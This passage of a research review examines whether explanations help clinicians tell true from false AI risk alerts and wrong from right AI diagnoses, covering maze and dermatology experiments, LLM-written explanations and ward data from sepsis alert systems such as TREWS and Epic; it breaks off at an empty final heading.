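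An explanation cannot replace the patient's data. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to construct an illustrative treatment decision, then estimated how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from explanations alone. All four types of explanation they tried helped much less than the full data, and the two feature-attribution methods helped less than the two that showed a similar case. If this also holds for alerts, a doctor who reads only the explanation is missing most of what she needs.

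The remaining possibility is that explanations make alerts cheaper to check.

### Cheaper checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's advice. In its main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can trace it and quickly see whether it runs through a wall. Because checking a route is easier than finding one, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the machine is often wrong.

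Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of these, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's advice, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. Of these, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the other three the benefit also appeared without explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes all involved mazes, trivia or other question-answering tasks. The only medical task, sepsis treatment, was among the 21 results that showed no benefit.

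Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the mechanism more directly, in five maze studies with 731 participants. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of a correct one, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth the effort. Highlighting a route reduced overreliance compared with giving the AI's answer alone in hard mazes, which take much more effort to solve without help, but not in easy or medium ones. Highlighted routes also led to less overreliance than written explanations, which are harder to follow, and a larger bonus for correct answers reduced it too. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit payment for an explanation, and they gave up about 17 more credits in a medium maze than in an easy one. Overreliance seems to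 be at least partly a choice, which designers can influence by making the AI's answers easier to check.

If this account is right, explanations on a ward should help most with patients who have many new results, like those in Hardt and colleagues' study. Reading through 40 results takes minutes, while a nurse can compare the three readings an explanation lists with the patient in front of her almost at once. The benefit should shrink if checking a listed reading takes as long as a full assessment. If the explanation names a lactate value, for instance, the only way to confirm it may be to draw blood again and wait for the result.

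### Where alerts differ from mazes

A person can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but a doctor can't check an alert this way because it predicts the future. At 6 p.m., nobody can verify that the man with pneumonia will need intensive care the next day. His doctor can only verify the readings behind the prediction. If a reading is wrong, the alert has less support, although the man may still be in danger for another reason. Even if all the readings are right, the alert may be false.

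Fok and Weld acknowledge these difficulties, noting that an AI system can be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one, and that verification is less useful when the outcome depends partly on chance. For risk alerts, chance may be the bigger problem, because even accurate risk estimates produce many false alerts, and these may contain no mistake for an explanation to expose.

Feature attributions, a common way to explain alerts, are also poorly suited to verification. Fok and Weld think people can rarely use attributions to confirm a recommendation, and that they are better at revealing a fatal flaw, such as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan but highlights an artefact outside the lung. Vasconcelos and colleagues have a similar reservation about SHAP, the method used for the daily plots at the hospital network described earlier. They add that their own participants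 were mostly online workers who received perfect explanations in a low-stakes task, and that they do not know whether the results extend to decisions with uncertain outcomes.

Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness matters less than verifiability in a single decision seems wrong for alerts. It is true of a maze, because a valid route proves there is a way out regardless of how the system found it. But when clinicians can check only the grounds for a prediction, they need to know what those grounds really were. Suppose an explanation attributes an alert to low blood pressure, and the nurse repeats the measurement, finds it normal and dismisses the alert. If the model had actually responded to the patient's breathing rate, she has checked the wrong reading and may have dismissed a true alert.

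An explanation meant to help clinicians check an alert may also discourage them from checking it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants who also received a written explanation used the documents less often, but did consult them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Nurses may behave differently from these online participants. If they behave similarly, a false alert with a plausible explanation would be the worst case, because nothing in the explanation would prompt them to look further.

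In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose having qualified experts verify opaque models' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to explain the models after the fact. For alerts, this would mean measuring PPV and similar figures at each hospital. Knowing that about 30% of alerts are true would help a nurse, but that figure applies to all 135 alerts in the 1,000-patient example, so she could not use it to pick out the 40 to act on.

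### Persuasion and discrimination

If clinicians act on more true alerts when they see explanations, they may be better at telling true alerts from false ones, or they may just be more willing to act on any alert. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects.

In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each alert gives the clinician an impression of how much danger the patient is in. True alerts give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The clinician acts whenever her impression is stronger than a certain cut-off, called the response criterion. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is *d′* ("d-prime"), and the formula is

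*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here, the hit rate is the share of true alerts that the clinician acts on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false alerts she acts on. Both describe the clinician, whereas sensitivity and specificity describe the model. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A clinician who acts on the same share of true and false alerts has a *d′* of 0, whether that share is 10% or 90%.

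The criterion has its own measure, *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. A lower *c* means the clinician is more ready to act. If only the criterion changes, the two rates rise or fall together and *d′* stays the same.

The table applies this to the 40 true and 95 false alerts from the 1,000-patient example, using invented response rates. Without explanations, clinicians act on 70% of the true alerts and 40% of the false ones, so *d′* is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78.

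| | True alerts acted on (of 40) | False alerts acted on (of 95) | *d′* | *c* | True alerts as a share of those acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 28 (70%) | 38 (40%) | 0.78 | −0.14 | 42% |
| Persuasive explanation | 32 (80%) | about 50 (52.5%) | 0.78 | −0.45 | 39% |
| Discouraging explanation | 24 (60%) | about 29 (30%) | 0.78 | 0.14 | 46% |
| Discriminating explanation | 28 (70%) | about 24 (25%) | 1.20 | 0.08 | 54% |

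With the persuasive explanation, clinicians act on four more true alerts and about twelve more false ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, and a hospital could get the same result by urging them to act more often. A researcher who counted only responses to true alerts would still call the explanation a success. The extra visits might be worthwhile if a missed deterioration is much worse than a needless visit.

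*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) suggests why explanations might persuade in this way. The letter comments on an experiment in which wrong advice about antidepressants did the most harm when the explanation cited features of the individual patient. Such an explanation may give the impression that the model has assessed the whole patient as a doctor would, when it has only estimated one risk. A list of a patient's three most worrying results could easily have the same effect.

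The discouraging explanation moves the criterion the other way. It might list weak or odd reasons for every alert, true or false, making clinicians more sceptical of all of them. They then act on about nine fewer false alerts, which looks like less overreliance, but they also dismiss four more true ones.

Only the discriminating explanation improves *d′*. With it, clinicians act on as many true alerts as before and on about 14 fewer false ones. Even a perfect explanation could not raise *d′* indefinitely, because some patients who will deteriorate look exactly like others who will not. Fok and Weld object for this reason to judging people's reliance on AI by outcomes. In their example, two loan applicants are identical, but one repays and the other defaults. The same objection applies to *d′*, because mistakes that nobody could have avoided also lower it. It still allows a fair comparison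 of clinicians with and without explanations, as long as both groups see equally difficult alerts.

Suppose the explanation in this example works only by exposing faults such as a loose probe, and that clinicians would otherwise act on 40% of the alerts with such faults, as they do with false alerts in general. To reduce the number of false alerts acted on from 38 to 24, the explanation would have to expose a fault in about 36 of the 95 false alerts, and clinicians would have to notice it every time. The explanation also must not lead them to dismiss any true alert they would otherwise have acted on. If most false alerts come from accurate readings in patients who do not deteriorate, there may not be 36 faults to find.

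## Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice more often when it is explained?

To test whether explanations help clinicians tell right AI advice from wrong, researchers have to give them some wrong advice on purpose. This would be unsafe with real patients, so they use written cases, photographs or a mannequin, and compare how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice.

Five experiments reported between 2021 and 2026 tested 950 clinicians in this way. In each, the AI suggested a diagnosis or a treatment rather than issuing a risk alert, so overreliance meant accepting a wrong diagnosis or a poor prescription. The first three tested saliency maps, lists of patient features, prescribing rules and similar displays. The last two added explanations written by language models, which read much more like a colleague's advice.

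### Biased diagnoses and poor prescriptions

The largest experiment ran in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, after regulators had called for explanations as a protection against model errors. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model. In the other three, the researchers supplied biased predictions, with systematic rather than random errors. Of the participants, 226 also saw a common type of image-based explanation, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

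Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased predictions did 11.3 points of harm, and explanations appeared to prevent 2.3 points of it, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Any true effect in that range fits the data reasonably well, so explanations could make biased advice slightly more harmful or prevent nearly two-thirds of the harm. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, but it didn't rule out a modest one.

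The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the effect had to be about 7 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a true effect of 2.3 points, the researchers would have needed more than nine times as many clinicians, or over 4,000. Explanations did not fully protect clinicians from biased predictions, since those who saw explanations still did clearly worse with biased predictions than with no AI at all.

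The explanations also seemed to help slightly with the standard model, by 1.5 points. If they had only made clinicians more likely to follow the model, they should have helped with good predictions and hurt with bad ones. Two small gains are consistent with clinicians getting better at telling good predictions from bad, but both could easily be due to chance.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment, is often cited as evidence that explanations do harm. In it, 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, each chose antidepressants for invented patients in five cases without AI and twelve with a simulated AI. In eight of the twelve, the AI recommended a drug that a panel of five experts had rated as a best choice, and in the other four, one they had rated as a worst choice. For example, it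 might put venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines advise against this. The other four drugs on its list of five remained reasonable.

The recommendations came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. The feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The heuristic explanation gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The researchers scored each choice as 1, 0.5 or 0 according to the experts' ratings. Without AI, the average score was 0.357.

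| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, and this was the only combination that differed significantly from the score without AI. To isolate the effect of the explanation, this score has to be compared with the score for the same wrong advice without an explanation, which was 0.298. The difference is 0.036, and Jacobs and colleagues don't report it as significant. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the interval runs from about 0.10 worse to 0.03 better with the explanation. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the experiment had little power to detect a difference between them. The result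 gives some reason to worry about feature lists, which are also a common way to explain alerts, but it doesn't show that they make wrong advice more harmful.

The clinicians were not especially trusting. They averaged 0.384 on cases with correct recommendations, where following every recommendation would have scored 1. Wrong advice still lowered their average to 0.299. They rated wrong advice as slightly less useful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), but they were about as confident in the choices they made after seeing it. Some of them may have sensed that a recommendation was poor without working out why, and explanations didn't measurably help them work it out.

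### Do doctors look at the explanation when the advice is unsafe?

An explanation can expose bad advice only if the clinician looks at it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked in a simulation room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. In each scenario, the doctor assessed a patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed a fictional AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could change the prescription. Some of the recommendations were unsafe, and seriously wrong doses of fluid or noradrenaline can be fatal.

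The screen always showed four explanations together: similar cases from the training data, the predicted mortality, the importance of each patient feature, and a comparison of the values the system assigned to different treatments. If doctors used the explanations to check suspicious advice, they should have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe.

Clinicians looked more at the AI screen as a whole when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended doses, though Nagendran and colleagues may overstate this slightly when they attribute nearly all of it to the recommendation. The averages of 94 and 75 appear to be for a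 single explanation. If so, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations.

The doctors also blinked about twice as often when they looked at the AI displays as when they looked at the patient, monitor or chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have studied the AI displays less closely. Yet they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys of what clinicians find helpful.

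After unsafe advice, the doctors' final noradrenaline doses differed from the recommended doses by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 after safe advice. Part of this gap may reflect how extreme the unsafe recommendations were. For fluid, the doctors' final doses were about equally far from the recommendations after safe and unsafe advice. The experiment can't show whether explanations helped the doctors resist unsafe advice, because every doctor saw an explanation with every recommendation.

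Doctors may ignore explanations because the recommendation alone tells them enough, which would explain this result. An intensive-care doctor who has just chosen a dose can quickly see that a very different one looks wrong, whereas a nurse who reads that a patient's risk has risen to 0.24 has no figure of her own to compare it with. If so, nurses may pay more attention to the explanation of an alert, which could help or mislead them.

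### Explanations written by language models

A saliency map shows a doctor where to look, but she has to interpret it herself. A language model can generate an explanation of what the finding is and why it matters. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes explanations more useful or only more convincing in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers trained an image classifier and showed each person 12 photographs, selected so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw the classifier's diagnosis and confidence alone, or with one of three explanations: a saliency map, three similar images, or a short text written by the language model GPT-4V. The similar images always showed the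 condition the classifier had diagnosed, even when that diagnosis was wrong.

The text had a similar bias. GPT-4V received the photograph with the classifier's diagnosis and had to explain that diagnosis rather than make its own. The instructions didn't give it the option to disagree. Its explanations therefore justified another model's answer and didn't necessarily reflect how that model reached it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

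| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column, so the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This is what we would expect if the displays made the advice more persuasive rather than helping clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the text widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice by 11 points (interval 1 to 22). Its separate effects on results with right advice and with wrong advice were not statistically significant, so the evidence for greater persuasion comes from the two combined.

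Overall accuracy, shown in the right-hand column, can be misleading. The text looks like the best explanation there because the AI was right five times out of six, but it did the most damage when the AI was wrong. Anyone who tested it with such a model and reported only overall accuracy would still recommend it.

The results for radiologists were more complicated. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the rest got advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed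 the five most likely conditions, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought format gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than planted. The model was right in 75% of cases with the standard output, 80% with chain of thought, and 65% with the first item on the differential list.

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the control group and 7.2 points above the group that saw the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this.

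| Format | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |
| Differential diagnosis (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.)

Chain of thought did much better than the differential list, but only very slightly better than the standard output, which gave little or no explanation. Calculated from the percentages and group sizes, radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 92% of its right ones with chain of thought, compared with about 28% and 89% with the standard output. That gives a *d′*, which measures how well they told right diagnoses from wrong ones, of about 1.9 with chain of thought and 1.8 with the standard output. There were only four wrong diagnoses in one format and five in the other.

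Chain of thought did better partly because GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right in that format. This can't explain the whole advantage, because the format kept a significant lead after the researchers adjusted for the correctness of the model's diagnoses and explanations. The reasoning may have helped radiologists find the right diagnosis after they rejected the wrong one, for instance because it included a relevant finding. But chain of thought no longer had a significant effect when the researchers compared only cases on which GPT-4's answers were equally right or wrong in all three formats.

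The result for the differential list is more worrying, because doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 made different mistakes in this format, some of which may have been harder to spot. A list of the top three reasons for an alert could also seem complete when it isn't, but this experiment did not test that.

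### Does expertise protect clinicians?

The second experiment by Xu and colleagues gave the most encouraging result of the five. They asked 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs. The physicians could enter up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was correct on 79% of the images, and the experiment used the same four kinds of display as the lay experiment.

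With AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for about 33% of images, up from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any display. Language-model text had misled lay people the most, but it did not measurably reduce physicians' accuracy. It helped physicians the least overall, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues think lay people use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians check it against what they already know.

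The physicians may have lost little accuracy because they had little to lose. They started out diagnosing only 11.5% of images correctly. Even if every physician had copied every wrong diagnosis, accuracy on those images could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming that they were as hard as the others. Lay people started at 69.7% on a question with two possible answers, so their accuracy could fall much further. The experiment was also imprecise. When the AI was wrong, the interval for accuracy with language-model text, compared with the plain diagnosis, ran from 9 points worse to 15 points better. The physicians may have resisted wrong advice, or they may have replaced their own wrong answers with the AI's.

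Xu and colleagues gave the same images to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They called participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right "deferential". The deferential share was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test were also less likely to be deferential.

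This comparison is fairer, but its measure of deference also reflects ignorance. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly. If the AI is wrong about two images, she has a 78% chance of getting both wrong and being counted as deferential. A physician who knows more would get more of these images right and so look less deferential. A better measure would be how often participants wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis, as in the radiology experiment.

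The other experiments give little reason to think that expertise is enough to catch wrong advice. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty, but they still followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses in the better formats and most of them with the differential list. Radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty also did better with chain of thought than with the list. Wrong advice also lowered scores in the antidepressant experiment, where most of the prescribers were psychiatrists.

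In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who reported more familiarity also chose worse drugs, on average, and were more confident in their choices. Either they had learned to distrust the AI in general but not to recognize when it was wrong, or they had overrated both their knowledge of machine learning and their drug choices.

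Medical knowledge probably helps when it gives a clinician an independent answer to compare with the AI's. If so, the timing of the advice may also matter. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's advice from the start. Among physicians who had language-model text, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI came first, but there was no significant difference between the two orders after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Alerts usually arrive before a nurse or doctor has made a fresh assessment, so the clinician assesses the patient with the alert already in mind.

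### How strong is the evidence as a whole?

Four of the experiments allow a comparison between wrong advice with an explanation and wrong advice with little or no explanation. The eye-tracking experiment doesn't, because all of its conditions included explanations.

| Task and participants | Measure | Little or no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, 457 hospital clinicians | Change in accuracy, in points | −11.3 | −9.1 |
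| Antidepressants, 220 prescribers | Change in score (0 to 1) | −0.059 | −0.095 (features); −0.030 (prescribing rules) |
| Melanoma, 623 lay people | Change in accuracy, in points | −14.6 | −15.3 (saliency map); −17.0 (similar images); −21.1 (text) |
| Skin disease, 153 primary care physicians | Change in accuracy, in points | About 0 | About 0 |
| Radiology, 101 radiologists | Wrong diagnoses followed | About 28% | 30% (chain of thought); 63–80% (differential list) |

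None of these explanations clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice. Two reduced it slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance, and several seem to have increased it. The experiments differ so much in task, display and measure that averaging their results would mean little. Still, if explanations reliably helped clinicians catch errors, at least one of the larger experiments should have shown a substantial benefit.

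Results were somewhat more favourable in a systematic review of medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. They report that explanations based on similar examples, or on clinical concepts such as an irregular border, improved both clinicians' opinions and objective results in several studies, including some assessments of automation bias. Feature attributions such as saliency maps mostly improved clinicians' opinions, while their effect on decisions was "less clear".

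Ud Din and colleagues also call this body of research "methodologically fragile". They excluded a further 90 papers at the last stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They rated studies with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and those with 10 to 19 as having at least a moderate risk. The eye-tracking experiment had 19 doctors, so it would fall just within the second group. Many of the reviewed studies also measured whether clinicians understood, trusted or liked an explanation, and the eye-tracking results show that such ratings may reveal little about what doctors do.

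The favourable result for similar examples needs testing on cases where the AI is wrong. In the melanoma experiment, similar images helped lay people more than a saliency map did when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, possibly because all the images shared the AI's diagnosis. Including similar-looking harmless moles would have given people a reason to doubt a wrong diagnosis of melanoma. An alert could do the same by showing past patients with similar readings who recovered as well as those who went to intensive care.

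### How a wrong diagnosis differs from a false alert

The most important difference is how often the AI is right. Apart from the trial with deliberately biased predictions, the experiments that reported the AI's accuracy used systems that were right 65% to 83% of the time, whereas a ward alert may be right 30% of the time or less. In the melanoma results, language-model text raised lay people's accuracy by an extra 4.8 points compared with the plain diagnosis when the AI was right, and lowered it by an extra 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The text therefore does more harm than good if the AI is right less than about 58% of the time. If the AI were right only 30% of the time and people responded the same way, their accuracy would fall by about 11 points with the text and about 8 with the plain diagnosis alone.

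They probably wouldn't respond the same way for long. People who receive mostly false alerts learn to discount them, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done. Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was, because they saw only 6 to 20 pieces of advice. Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians wouldn't form a general opinion of the AI. Overreliance was therefore the main danger in the experiments, while on a ward the bigger danger may be that tired staff ignore true alerts. A persuasive explanation could help there by restoring some of the attention that true alerts deserve, but it would also bring back some of the wasted visits.

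Alerts are also one-sided, because an alerting system sends a message only when it estimates that a patient is in danger. A diagnostic AI can classify a mole as harmless, and it helped lay people mainly by correcting those who were too quick to suspect cancer. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points for harmless moles but only 0.5 points for melanomas, and almost all of their overall improvement came from the harmless moles. An alert gives no such reassurance, so an explanation would have to provide it, perhaps by listing the results that count against deterioration.

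On the other hand, a false alert is easier to answer correctly than a wrong diagnosis. A nurse who dismisses a false alert has made the right decision, but a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, and accuracy scores count her as wrong if she fails. These scores therefore miss some errors that clinicians caught, especially in the skin disease experiment, where physicians rarely knew the right diagnosis. The melanoma task and the radiologists' rates of following wrong advice are closer to the choice between acting on an alert and dismissing it.

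Wrong advice also does more harm in some tasks than in others. A prescriber who follows it gives the patient an unsuitable drug, whereas a nurse who acts on a false alert may only spend five minutes at the bedside. She can also repeat a measurement before she calls a doctor. Clinicians should therefore follow doubtful alerts more readily than doubtful prescribing advice, and some behaviour that would count as overreliance in an experiment would be sensible caution on a ward.

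One of the AI's errors in the melanoma experiment closely resembles a false alert. The classifier diagnosed melanoma in a mole that was abnormal but not cancerous. GPT-4V's text cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border, which are standard warning signs, and participants followed the wrong diagnosis. An alert for a patient who is ill but stable can come with an equally convincing list of readings. The melanoma participants saw only a photograph and, like most participants in these experiments, who had only a written case or an image, could not investigate further. A nurse who receives an alert can examine the patient, ask him how he feels and check whether the probe is still on his finger. If explanations are useful mainly for deciding what to check, experiments with fixed cases will underestimate their value.

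## What happens with explained alerts on hospital wards?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that attached explanations to a random half of a hospital's live risk alerts and compared how staff responded to each half. The evidence from wards comes from records of how staff responded to particular systems and from interviews with users. Unlike experiments with written cases, the records show how clinicians treat true and false alerts during a shift. But they don't compare alerts with and without explanations, so they can't show what effect the explanations had.

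### A sepsis alert with starred reasons

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built one of the best-documented systems, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which predicts sepsis. When it sends an alert, a doctor or other prescriber opens a page in the patient's record and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), the page explains the alert by listing the model's input measurements and their values, with a star beside the most important measurements.

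The developers chose the stars by replacing each value with the population average and ranking the values by how much the predicted risk changed. This feature attribution uses an average patient as its baseline, so it explains why the risk is high but not why it has risen.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS flagged 31,591 patient stays, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Henry and colleagues report response rates of 6% to 45% for most other systems. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis according to a later analysis of their records, so roughly three-quarters of the alerts were false. The table, calculated from the published counts, divides the evaluated alerts by whether the patient had sepsis.

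| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 (71%) | about 5,300 (25%) | 10,644 (38%) |
| Not confirmed | about 2,200 (29%) | about 15,400 (75%) | 17,599 (62%) |

Clinicians confirmed true alerts nearly three times as often as false ones (a *d′* of about 1.2), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But one in eight of the alerts they did not confirm was for a patient with sepsis.

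The *d′* may be too high, because treatment can help turn a doubtful patient into a recorded sepsis case, as with the Epic model. But some patients may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician looked, so a few of the apparent mistakes were probably correct at the time.

The explanations shown with alerts from TREWS, a sepsis alert system, probably contributed little to its benefits. In 2018 and 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked each value against a fixed limit. They didn't think that knowing why it had raised a particular alert would change their decisions. They had little time to look at which features mattered and preferred to check the alert against the patient. One emergency doctor pointed out that the system can't help with information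 it doesn't have.

The designers had made that check easier. After early feedback from clinicians, they delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that anyone who followed it up would find something to verify. Fok and Weld recommend making checking easier, but here the improvement came from the timing of the alert, not its explanation. The delay also leaves less time to act.

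Among patients with sepsis who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts that they evaluated within three hours. These are the true alerts that an explanation would have had to help with. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked key signs of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. A list of starred values can't make up for the absence of a sign such as fever, and it might strengthen the mistaken impression that the patient doesn't have sepsis by drawing attention to how ordinary the values look. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night, possibly because of their workload, which an explanation would add to if it took long to read.

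### Epic's sepsis and deterioration models

The Epic Sepsis Model is much more widely used. According to company figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. Most alerts from either version are false. Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with patient outcomes, so their results don't show how staff interpreted the alerts or any reasons shown with them.

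*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The figure is second-hand and hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues found that the first version of the model had a PPV per stay of between 7% and 14%. If the PPV was 13%, staff who responded to 13% of alerts could have picked out exactly the true ones, or they could have responded at random and missed 87% of the patients with sepsis. The health system would have to report responses to true and false alerts separately to show which is closer to the truth.

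Late alerts give staff another reason to ignore them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments, where the first version of the model sent an alert in 7,183 visits during 2023. The patient had sepsis in 31% of these visits, but PPV was only 7.6% when counting only sepsis within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis. Even a faithful explanation of such an alert would often list findings the doctor had already seen.

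At Stanford Hospital, staff alerted by the Epic Deterioration Index had to look for the reasons themselves. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's use on four medical units. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and the doctor and prompted them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. They were free to decide what to do next. In an earlier test at the hospital, that threshold had a positive predictive value of about 20%, so around four in five alerts were probably false.

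Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with those whose highest score was just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first set off an alert. At the threshold, the alert and meeting reduced the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1). There was no clear effect on deaths.

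The estimate is imprecise, and it would include any emergency calls that staff no longer felt they needed after discussing the patient. Gallo and colleagues also tested the score, the alert and the meeting together and did not try to separate their effects. Even so, the result suggests that a system whose alerts are mostly false can be useful if staff have a set way of investigating them. The study does not report how many alerts staff dismissed, and the hospital did not compare different explanations.

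### What clinicians say about explained alerts

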